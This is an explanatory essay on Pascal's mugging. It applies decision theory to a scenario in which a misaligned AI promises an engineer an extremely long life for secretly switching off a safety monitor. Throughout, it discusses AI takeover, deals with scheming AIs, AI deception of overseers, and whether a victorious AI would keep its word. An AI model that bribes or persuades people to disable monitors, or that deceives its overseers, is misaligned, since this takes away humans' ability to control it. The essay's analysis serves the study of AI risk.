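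A narrower rule would forbid paying for a plan you could have for less. The dealer can get around this rule by slightly changing the odds in the gamble he sells, so that it no longer exactly matches the one you could keep for free.

Kosonen notes that people with unbounded utility who discount nothing are also vulnerable to money pumps, though different ones, which use gambles with infinitely many possible results. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly favour paying Bostrom's mugger. For the engineer, the reversal is more worrying than the lost half cent, because it means that a small reward can outweigh a disaster of any size if the disaster is unlikely enough.

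### Giving small chances less weight

Buchak's risk-weighted theory reduces small probabilities without erasing them. It starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the possible results have utilities u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, the gamble is worth

u1 + r(p2) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2),

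where p2 is the chance of getting at least u2, and p3 is the chance of getting u3. The function r turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p^2 instead. An even chance of 100 years or immediate death is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 years, so this person would keep 40 certain years.

This kind of caution helps against modest promises. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,400 years has an expected value of 1.4 years, but it is worth only about 12 hours to someone who squares probabilities. However, if each year counts equally, the AI can always make up for this by promising more years. The table shows the length of life the AI must promise before an engineer would stake 40 years on a 1-in-1,000 chance.

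| Weight given to a probability p | Promised life needed |
|---|---|
| p | 40,000 years |
| p^2 | 40 million years |
| p^3 | 40 billion years |
| p^10 | 4 × 10^31 years |
| zero if p is below 1 in 500 | No promise is enough |

Only a weight of exactly zero stops every such offer, and giving small probabilities no weight is discounting again, with its problems.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

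Christian Tarsney proposes a more permissive standard that does not use expected value. On his view, rationality requires only that you avoid any option that another option stochastically dominates. Russell argued that the stochastic dominance principle conflicts with separability.

Considered on its own, a long shot never dominates a sure gain. Compare five certain years of life with a 1% chance of 1,000 years. The sure option is far more likely to give you at least five years, but only the gamble can give you 1,000. Neither dominates, so you may choose either.

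Background uncertainty can change this, as it did in Wilkinson's argument about ancient India. Here the uncertainty is about everything else that affects how well your life goes.

The effect is easy to calculate if your uncertainty about everything else follows a Laplace distribution, a curve that peaks in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. Let b be the average distance from the middle, measured in happy years. A chance p of gaining V years then dominates a sure gain of s years if

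p × (1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b).

With b = 1,000 years, a 1% chance of the prize is better than five sure years once the prize reaches about 690 years. By expected value, the gamble would be better for any prize above 500 years.

As V grows, the left side approaches p but never exceeds it. If p is below 1 − e^(−s/b), no prize is large enough to make the gamble compulsory. The stake and the background uncertainty determine this cutoff, so nobody has to choose it.

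| Stake | Cutoff if b is 20 years | Cutoff if b is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 happy day | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 365,000 |
| 1 happy year | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 happy years | 22% | 0.5% |

An engineer who puts the chance of delivery at 1 in 1,000 may therefore refuse to risk a career worth five happy years, whatever the AI promises. But the engineer would have to give up a day if the promise were large enough. The table leaves out the case of risking all 40 remaining years, because losing them would also remove much of the background uncertainty assumed in the calculation.

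The cutoffs are much lower for someone who cares about the whole world, because its total value is far more uncertain than the value of one life. If the spread of that uncertainty, b, were a trillion years, the cutoff for a stake of five years would be 1 in 200 billion. However small the chance, some gamble on it is required if the spread is wide enough.

Tarsney's standard places very few limits on people who have no such uncertainty. They may choose one certain hour of life over a 99.9% chance of a million years. The standard also never forbids a gamble merely because its chance of success is tiny. Under this standard, Pascal may keep his wallet or hand it over.

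### Setting the theory aside

Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that any formal rule will cover these cases. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, he argues that we can avoid choosing between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity if we stop treating formal decision theory as the test of rationality. He compares decision theory to physics, where quantum mechanics and general relativity both look universal, but physicists have not reconciled them and don't apply both to every problem. Many decision theorists already accept that their methods fail for the St. Petersburg game.

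Schwitzgebel also thinks we may actually be in the infinite case. He takes standard physical theory to suggest that almost every action probably has infinitely many good and bad consequences. If we count them all, the expected value of such an action is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

He had earlier defended a kind of discounting, but he doesn't favor a precise threshold above which ordinary calculation applies. He thinks decision theory stops working somewhere below a vague level of probability, and that people can then reasonably ignore its results. He won't say exactly where this happens because he thinks nobody can.

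The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected in the comments that blaming formal models may be a cop-out. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they use a formula. If no response is reasonable, Chappell argued, the problem is with the idea of what we ought to do, and dropping the mathematics won't solve it.

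Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit yourself in advance. The best response might be unknowable until the devil appears, or several responses might be equally good. Meeting such a devil would upset so many of his beliefs that he can't predict what he would do. He is also unsure whether someone living that long would still be him in the relevant sense, or whether the value of extra years simply adds up.

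*Puzzles for Some*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an informal way to stop trading. Before each trade, you draw a ball from an urn, and you accept the trade if the ball is black and stop if it isn't. If nine balls in ten are black and you put each one back, you will accept nine trades on average, and your ticket will probably still have a better than 99% chance of working.

A commenter asked why this was better than taking a fixed number of tickets, N. Someone whose first ball was not black would be disappointed, which suggests that they never wanted to leave that trade to chance. The post's author conceded that a fixed number was probably better. Another commenter also favoured stopping at N, but found it hard to justify not going on to N + 1.

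The lack of a stopping rule matters more for an AI's offer than for the devil's last ticket, which almost everyone would refuse. People ordinarily calculate with chances of 1 in 1,000, but not with promises of a quadrillion years. Schwitzgebel's view allows the engineer to stop calculating at some point, but the AI can argue that the engineer hasn't reached that point yet.

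## The case that expected value itself favours refusal

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal multiplies the chance that the mugger will keep his promise by the number of happy days promised, and pays. A full expected-value calculation would also require him to lower his estimate of that chance as the promise grows, and to compare all the possible consequences of paying with those of refusing. Some writers think that anyone who does this properly will refuse, even without putting a ceiling on the value of life or ignoring chances below some threshold. Their arguments apply when the listener has to estimate the odds, as the engineer does with the AI, but not to the devil's tickets, where the odds are fixed.

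### A penalty for leverage

One simple reply is that Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion was too high. Yudkowsky says in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that he would put the chance that a random person has the powers Bostrom's mugger claims below 1 in 10^18. The mugger promises 10^18 happy days, so at those odds the offer is worth less than the one day Pascal gives up.

Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its description, supports even lower estimates. A story that takes more than 332 bits to specify starts with a probability below one in a googol (10^100). That is low enough to justify refusing a mugger who offers to save a googol lives for five dollars. But he can offer to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) instead, which barely lengthens the story.

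The economist Robin Hanson suggested a second penalty. Very few people can be in a unique position to decide the fate of N others, so the larger N is, the more you should doubt that you are one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. He reasons that at most 10 people can be solely responsible for an event, and that at most 10 occasions can decide one person's fate. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of holding such power over N people.

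If the prior probability of a payoff of size N is at most c/N, the expected gain is at most

(c/N) × N = c.

Naming a bigger number no longer helps the mugger, because the probability falls as fast as the promise grows.

The leverage penalty isn't enough alone, because saving c lives in expectation may still be a good deal for five dollars. With Yudkowsky's figure, c could be as high as 100. He imagines a listener who sets the probability at exactly 1/N, expects to save one life for the five dollars, and haggles the mugger down to a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives. The expected value summed over all possible promises is also infinite, because a promise of N lives adds about one life to the total, a promise of N + 1 adds another, and so on.

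Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. If the story takes 100 bits to specify, the 100 lives shrink to fewer than 10^−28, and the infinite sum should converge. He thinks even people who never meet a mugger need some penalty of this kind, since otherwise their expected utilities have no definite value. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the mugging mentions a related proof by Peter de Blanc about agents that have unbounded utilities and give every computable hypothesis some probability.

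### When the mugger shows evidence

A penalty this strong can make a person impossible to persuade. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. The Muggle would refuse a mugger's offer to save a googolplex lives, even after the mugger tore open the sky and people in the next street screamed at what they saw. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, he would need more than a googol bits of evidence. At a megabit per second, roughly the rate at which the eyes send information to the brain, receiving that much would take about 10^87 years. Even then, it would be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the experience.

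Later, a physicist shows the Muggle a simple equation that fits all the data on dark energy. If the equation is true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, so people alive today would have enormous leverage over the future. The Muggle has to reject the equation, no matter how good the data are.

Yudkowsky found that the penalty need not lead to this behaviour. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if the mugger is lying. Seeing it raises a prior of 1/N to about a billion/N. The expected benefit of paying is then about a billion lives, which depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. The listener therefore pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying.

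Yudkowsky thinks this is better than being a Muggle, but suspiciously clever. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his original estimate had been badly wrong, pay the five dollars and listen. He would do this only for evidence he had seen, so he refuses when his imaginary mugger argues that he should pay now because he would pay after seeing such evidence.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken. It presents this as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but accepts that some long shots would still be worth taking and that evidence could overturn this confidence.

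This is a serious limitation for the engineer. Complexity penalties work best against a stranger in an alley whose offer depends on magic or simulated worlds. An AI that can do original research is already showing evidence of unusual abilities, and its offer requires neither, so the penalty is small.

### Does the penalty cover your own lifespan?

Hanson's penalty applies to claims of power over other people, because among N people only a few can determine what happens to all the rest. But all N could live for a trillion years, so the penalty does not seem to apply to a promise to lengthen the listener's own life.

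*Pascal's Muggle* also describes a version that counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of counting people. One could extend this to a single life by treating each year as a point. The year the engineer accepts the offer would then determine a trillion later years, and very few years have that much influence.

Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a closer analogue, the Prudential Doomsday Argument. According to the original doomsday argument, if humanity were going to colonise the stars, almost everyone would live later than us, so our early position is evidence that it won't. The prudential version applies this reasoning to one life. If you were going to live for millions of years, you would spend almost all of that time far older than you are now. If you treat the present as a random moment from your life, it would then be surprising to find yourself so young.

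Suppose that, before considering your age, you see a 1% chance of a very long life of N years and otherwise expect to live to 80. A random year of your life is certain to fall within the first 80 if you live to 80, and has an 80/N chance of doing so if you live for N years. Bayes's theorem then gives these results.

| Promised lifespan in years | Chance before considering your age | Chance afterwards | Expected years from the promise |
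|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1% | about 1 in 9,900 | 0.8 |
| 800,000 | 1% | about 1 in 990,000 | 0.8 |
| 80 million | 1% | about 1 in 99 million | 0.8 |

The last column stays the same because the chance falls in proportion to the length of the promise, just as it does under the leverage penalty. The argument also counts against promises of copies. If you were going to have a million simulated copies, nearly all your moments would be simulated, so being unsimulated now would be surprising, provided you can tell that you are unsimulated.

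Bostrom objected that you should treat the present as a random moment from everyone's lives, not just your own. Suppose half of all people live for 80 years and half for 80,000. Both groups have the same number of years before age 80, so being under 80 tells you nothing about which group you belong to. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that this works only if you already know how long people in general will live, which nobody knows about a future with life extension.

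A common defence against the original doomsday argument is that your existence is evidence that many people exist, which cancels the effect of being early. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt this defence carries over. Your present moment might be evidence that there are many moments, but it doesn't favour a few long lives over many short ones with the same total number of moments.

The Prudential Doomsday Argument therefore withstands two of its best-known objections, though it still relies on treating the present as a random draw, which is hard to justify. It also gives little reason to refuse once there is evidence for the promise. In the example, evidence that is 50 times more likely if the promise is true would raise the expected years from 0.8 to about 40, as many as the engineer has left. For a life of 1,400 years, being young reduces the odds by a factor of only about 18, and a good clinical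 trial could outweigh that.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a more everyday argument in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled this by starting each beer with the equivalent of 10 average reviews, at 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews would then raise a beer's rating only to about 4.0, and a hundred to about 4.9.

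Karnofsky thinks people should treat estimates of an action's value in the same way. Experience gives you a prior, which is a sense of how much good your actions usually do. Suppose this prior follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Someone then gives you an estimate, X, whose error follows a bell curve with a spread of s. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The adjusted value is

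X/(1 + s^2).

A mugger's claim is such a rough estimate that the true value could easily be zero or twice the amount claimed. Karnofsky therefore sets s, the standard deviation of the estimate's error, equal to X, the estimate itself. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X^2), which falls as the claim grows beyond X = 1.

| Estimated value | Spread of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
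| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 30 | about 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 500 |

If one unit is a happy year, Karnofsky's formula values a vague promise of 1,000 years at about nine hours and a vague promise of a million years at about 30 seconds. The usual way of being cautious is to assume that the promise is probably worthless. Someone who puts that chance at 99.99% still values a promise of a million years at 100 years, and the value rises with the length of the promise.

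The last two rows show that the adjusted value approaches the estimate as evidence reduces the error. The error would have to be no more than about 14 years to justify an engineer risking a career worth five happy years for a promise of 1,000 years. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support, because their errors tend to cancel. A hundred arguments from the same AI would not count as a hundred independent sources.

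This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the prior is a bell curve. With a standard deviation of one happy year, the prior chance that an action gains you 40 years is less than 1 in 10^349, yet antibiotics and heart surgery have given many people that much. A bell curve also suits quantities that vary smoothly, whereas an AI will either keep its promise or break it. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards their priors, but said that the mugger's case doesn't fit this kind of distribution.

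A different prior can reverse the result. If gains ten times as large are one-tenth as likely, a bigger promise doesn't change the offer's expected value. If they are half as likely, each tenfold increase in the promise makes the expected value five times as large. Karnofsky has more confidence in the intuition behind his formula than in the formula itself. Several readers pointed out that he was rejecting only a careless way of estimating expected value, not expected value itself.

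### Many muggers

A mugger can also try to get around a falling probability. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He won't name one probability for promises of every size. Instead, he puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at

1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

Whatever number the mugger names, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day.

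The mugger then introduces his Boss. If the mugger was going to promise x days, the Boss will add 2^x other muggers who silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that a promise of x days has a probability of 1/2^x, so the extra muggers exactly cancel this factor. Each possible length now adds up to a millionth of a day to the total, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the total is infinite. Pascal thinks the Boss's story has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but infinity divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite. He could choose a formula that makes the probabilities fall faster, but the mugger points out that Pascal would only be doing so to avoid paying.

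A stranger then gives a better reply: one of the other muggers might reward Pascal with just as much bliss for refusing. This is wildly unlikely, but so is the original offer, and Pascal has no reason to think one likelier than the other. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to the remote rewards for paying, while he overlooks the remote rewards for refusing. If the two sets of rewards match, they cancel, leaving only the certain loss of his wallet if he pays. This argument adapts the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

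Hiller and Hasan do not think people should ignore all small chances. Driving for fun adds slightly to climate change, and no equally likely benefit cancels that harm. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any of a quadrillion moments, and although a knockout at any particular moment is very unlikely, stepping away makes it less likely at every one. Pascal should count a small chance whenever his choice makes a known difference to it.

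The usual objection is that the two sets won't match exactly. Yudkowsky points out that even if saving and killing 3^^^3 people started out equally likely, hearing the mugger say "save" would shift the odds slightly, enough to decide the matter. A commenter on his original post made the same point more simply, saying that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that someone who opens with an outrageous lie for profit is not a typical person.

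Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's request may even be evidence against his claim to have powers, since a being with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet and con artists often ask for one. If people without powers are a thousand times more likely to make this request than beings with them, hearing it divides the odds that the mugger has powers by a thousand. They also accept that Pascal may have to pay if he has reason to think that paying offers the better prospects.

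The engineer may be in that position. An AI under human control might need somebody to switch off a monitor, so the request isn't strong evidence against its story. The engineer can also name a particular system that might win power, but has no equally specific reason to expect a reward of the same size for refusing. The argument from symmetry works only while the listener knows almost nothing. If the AI promises a quadrillion years, and the chance of getting them by complying is one in 10 trillion higher than the chance of getting them by refusing, that difference is worth 100 years in expectation.

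### Other routes to a long life

The engineer can't assume that the chances balance exactly, but refusing may give a better chance of a very long life than accepting. Suppose helping the AI gives a 1% chance of a million years, and refusing gives a 5% chance of the same by other routes. Counting only these chances, accepting is worth 10,000 expected years and refusing 50,000. If both prizes are a billion years instead, the gap in favour of refusing is a thousand times larger.

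Besides anti-ageing medicine, cryonics and uploading, Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss growing a new body and brain from a detailed scan, which they call biological uploading.

Whether accepting closes these routes depends on how much the engineer's help matters. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning without the engineer, and that if people keep control, there is a 10% chance they give the engineer a very long life. Refusing then gives the engineer a 5% chance of a very long life, assuming the AI gives nothing to people who refused. Suppose also that if the AI wins, there is a 1% chance that it can reward its helpers and does so.

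| Engineer's choice | Chance that the AI wins | Long life through people | Long life through the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Accept, and help a little | 51% | 4.9% | 0.51% | 5.41% |
| Accept, and help a lot | 60% | 4% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Accept, and make victory certain | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Accepting is the worse choice for a selfish engineer if it raises the AI's chance of winning by more than about 5.6 percentage points. Below that threshold, accepting is slightly better, because the AI's promise then insures the engineer against its victory at little added risk. With a prize of a million years, even the 0.41-point gain in the second row is worth 4,100 years. Other routes therefore give the engineer a reason to refuse only when the help would be important.

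They also protect less if the AI can offer something that people can't. A 1% chance of 455 million years with backup copies has a far higher expected value than a 5% chance of 1,400 years from medicine. The engineer has to ask whether people who kept control could eventually build the same technology, and it is hard to see why they couldn't.

The AI might offer evidence by designing a treatment that reverses ageing in mice. This would make it more likely that the AI could reward the engineer, but people could use the treatment too, so the engineer's chance of a long life after refusing would also rise. Evidence favours the deal only if it shows that the AI would treat its helpers better than people would treat the engineer, and an AI that wants help has an incentive to fake such evidence.

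As a counterpoint, Gustafsson and Kosonen note that someone whose main hope of a long life lies in new technology should be more willing to accept risks from AI, since faster progress makes the technology more likely to arrive in time. This is a reason for a selfish person to support faster research, but it applies only weakly to a secret bargain that helps one system escape control.

### Long lives that go badly

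An AI with the power to keep someone alive for a million years could also make those years miserable. It might do so through indifference, through a mistake about what people enjoy, or because it uses copies of people for its own purposes. Let g be the added chance of a good long life from accepting, b the added chance of a bad one, and h the number of good years needed to make up for one bad year. For lives of V years, the net value is

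(g − h × b) × V.

Suppose g is 1%, b is 0.1%, and h is 1. A million-year offer is then worth 9,000 years. If h is 10, it is worth nothing. If h is 20, it is worth minus 10,000 years, and a promise of a billion years would be a thousand times worse. Once the bracket is negative, a longer promise gives the engineer a stronger reason to refuse. This is true even for someone with unbounded utility. A person who limits the value of good years but not the badness of suffering has even more reason to refuse.

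As with the good outcomes, only the difference between accepting and refusing counts. A victorious AI might mistreat everyone, or it might single out people who had refused to help, in which case b could be negative and the fear of a bad life would favour accepting. The form of the reward also matters, because an engineer who hands over a brain scan gives the AI the means to run copies that it might otherwise be unable to make.

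Demonstrating that the AI can run a human mind for a thousand subjective years does little to settle this, because such power makes both the good and bad outcomes more likely. The engineer would need evidence about how the AI would use that ability.

### Everyone else's chances

An engineer who cares about everyone equally has a much stronger reason to refuse. In the earlier calculation, the AI could overcome that refusal by promising a long enough life, because other people stood to lose only about 40 years each. But if people who keep control might extend the engineer's life, they might extend everyone else's too.

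Suppose each of eight billion people has a 10% chance of a very long life if people keep control, and none if the AI wins. Switching off the monitor raises the AI's chance of winning by d. The expected loss is then

8 billion × 10% × d = 800 million × d long lives.

The engineer's expected gain from the AI's promise is at most 1% of one long life. The expected loss is greater than that if d is above 1 in 80 billion. The length of the lives cancels out, so the AI can't change the answer by promising a longer life if everyone might otherwise have had a life that long.

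This result doesn't require complete impartiality. An engineer who values their own life a million times as much as each stranger's should still refuse if d is above 1 in 80,000.

The AI can respond by promising the engineer far more than anyone else could ever get. If the promised life is a billion times as long, the threshold for an impartial engineer rises from 1 in 80 billion to 1.25%. Or the AI can promise a long life to everyone. The impartial engineer would then have to compare the chance that the AI would do this with the chance that people would. On the figures used here, these are 1% and 10%, so refusing is still better. Strong evidence that the AI cared about people could reverse this, but an AI with such evidence could show it to everyone instead of making a private offer.

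### A mugging built on humanity's future

Impartial reasoners are vulnerable to a different mugging. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a stranger in a pub asking one of Pascal's descendants for a pint. The stranger says that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time.

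The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is real, gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, long enough for about ten quadrillion people to live, so the pint saves 10 expected lives. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. This still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, in return for £2.

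The leverage penalty is weaker here than it looks. Yudkowsky notes that if humanity may have a vast future, everyone alive now has unusual leverage over it. He considers a future containing 10^80 centuries of life, far more than Balfour's. The prior chance of being among the hundred billion people who come before it is about 10^−68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room supplies far more evidence than that. The penalty can still count against the stranger's claim that one pint is decisive, but it doesn't rule out stakes of this size.

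Balfour's mugger then argues that no stranger is needed, because driving to one shop rather than another slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant answers that the nearer shop has calming blue packaging and its rival has aggressive orange, so supporting the blue shop might one day keep a politician from a rash decision. The mugger admires the story but replies that having a story for each side doesn't make the risks equal, and that the smallest difference between them would outweigh everything else about the shopping trip.

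Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these remote risks cancel out, because we have no reason to think them more likely on one side than the other. This seems right for the colour of the packaging, but less convincing for risks that people can study, such as the effect of disabling a safety system.

An AI could use the same approach on an impartial engineer by claiming that a rival AI will kill everyone unless the engineer switches off the monitor. If the claim has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true and decisive, complying saves 10 lives in expectation. But if switching off the monitor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same catastrophe, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, and the engineer should refuse. If good evidence raised the chance that the claim was true and decisive to 1 in 1,000, expected value would favour switching off the monitor.

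Besides obeying or ignoring the claim, the engineer can show the evidence to colleagues, who could check it and act against the rival if it was genuine. This has little downside. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, even a small increase in the chance of deciding correctly has great expected value, so an impartial expected-value reasoner would usually check the claim rather than secretly switch off the monitor.

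## Whether a victorious AI would keep its promise, and fixed rules of refusal

Checking a claim with colleagues can show whether a rival AI exists, but not whether the AI making the offer will reward those who helped it once it has won. The probability that it will, k, depends on the goals a much more capable system will have when nobody can force it to do anything.

### Honour and the last round

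Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would have no sense of honour and no practical reason to keep its promise.

People often keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them. The usual explanation is that our ancestors dealt with the same people again and again, so they benefited from a good reputation. Those benefits came late, and evolution had no easy way to produce people who kept only the promises that would eventually benefit them, so it produced a general dislike of cheating instead. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same dislike. If it did produce something like honour, they expect a superintelligence to satisfy it in some strange way that did people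 no good.

Even humans often break their promises once they become much stronger than the other side. European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI takeover, pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local allies of the Spanish, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously, so history does not give a value for k.

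Their second argument uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each face two years in jail. Either can inform on the other, which takes one year off the informer's sentence and adds two to the other's. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they serve three years each. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish betrayal in the next round, so cooperating is often the better choice. That reason to cooperate disappears in a round that both know is the last. An AI that has won control of the world is in its last round with the engineer, who has already switched off the monitor and can't switch it back on.

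The AI might make the promise sincerely and still break it later. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at the age of four. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is sincere and a 10% chance that it would still keep a sincere promise after becoming a superintelligence. Then k is 5%. Even if a perfect lie detector showed that the AI was sincere, k would rise only to 10%.

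### The used-car problem

Some AIs might keep their word, but the engineer would have to know which ones. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difficulty with a used car that is worth $10,000 to you if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The salesman wants $8,000 and knows whether the car works, but you can't tell.

If you were buying from a random salesman, you would break even if 80% of them were honest. At 90%, the average car would be worth $9,000 and buying would make sense. But the salesmen can tell that you know nothing about cars, and the dishonest ones offer you their broken cars. If this cuts the share of working cars you are offered to 50%, you lose $3,000 on the average purchase. Persuading yourself that you have no other option doesn't help, and neither do more promises from the salesman, but learning to tell good cars from bad ones would.

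Yudkowsky and Soares think the closest parallel to a real AI is a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. They worked on a mathematical version of this situation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. PrudentBot also cooperates with suitable partners, but it defects against some programs that would cooperate no matter what it did.

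Two superintelligences might therefore be able to make a binding deal. The engineer can't read the AI's mind in this way, let alone the mind of the system it will become. The AI could offer tools for analysing its intentions, but the engineer would have no way to check them. A weaker AI might be mistaken about its future self, and a stronger one could probably design convincing fake tools.

The engineer therefore can't treat k as fixed, the way the odds on the devil's tickets are. An AI might be almost certain to keep its word to another superintelligence but extremely unlikely to keep its word to the engineer.

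### Paying in advance

People and companies that don't trust each other often use contracts, courts or payment in stages. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers how people might use such methods to make their own promises to AIs believable. A company could give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and hold most of it back until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

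The engineer has no equivalent, because the deal is secret, no court would enforce it, and no trustee would have power over the AI after it won. The AI has also shown that it will deceive the people who currently oversee it, which is a reason to doubt its promise to the engineer.

Shulman suggests that an AI could make its offers more attractive by providing immediate benefits that people can verify. It might send the engineer money, for example, which would compensate for some of the risk. But the payment would be little evidence that the AI would keep its larger promise, because an AI that planned to cheat would also pay a small sum to get the monitor switched off. The AI can't deliver the main reward, a thousand years of life, in advance.

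*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends that when people trade with AIs, they buy things they can check quickly, such as evidence that an AI has been misbehaving. It gives little weight to an AI's promise not to take over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also says that a promise not to kill us seems impossible to verify. The engineer is relying on such a promise, and the AI would have to keep it for centuries.

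Redwood Research notes that implausibly high offers may damage the credibility of the person making them. An honest AI has some reason to promise only what it expects to deliver, while a dishonest one can promise a billion years as easily as a hundred, so a very large number is weak evidence against the offer.

### How little it would cost to pay

The case for a higher k starts with how few resources the AI would need to keep its promise. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping all living people alive would probably delay a victorious AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Divided among eight billion people, a trillionth is about 1 part in 8 × 10^21 per person.

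In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky does not think an AI would spare us just because it would lose little by doing so, unless it also wanted to. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us by giving up that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send you but won't.

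Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. He also rejects the reply that people could trade for their sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both go on existing. Once cars replaced horses, it was no longer profitable to keep feeding every horse. An AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use than by trading with them.

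Readers of the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, found the comparison with Arnault unfair. One pointed out that he has given around $100 million to charity. Another imagined that Arnault had seized a company you founded, which earned $77 a year, and built it into his fortune. This reader thought he might well agree to keep paying you the $77 so that you didn't starve. The engineer's request is stronger still because the AI promised the payment in return for help, but that matters only if the AI cares about debts, which is the point in dispute.

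A tiny fraction can also be a large amount. Suppose the AI could reach a billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. A trillionth of that is 100 million stars, or about one star for every 80 people. An AI whose goals had diminishing returns would lose very little of what it valued by giving up those stars. One that valued each additional star as much as the first would weigh each star against its slight concern for 80 people, and might keep the star.

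### Whether the AI might care a little

Paul Christiano thinks that such slight concerns could decide whether humans survive. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He expected most of the danger to come from conflict, since an AI fighting a rival might kill people to gain a few days' advantage.

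Soares answered that he was writing about an AI completely indifferent to people. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that an AI could care about people in many ways that they would hate. It might edit them to suit its other preferences, or scan everyone's brain and leave the copies in a small simulated world where the first to master the system became dictators forever. An AI that had promised an engineer indefinite life could do something like this and consider the promise kept.

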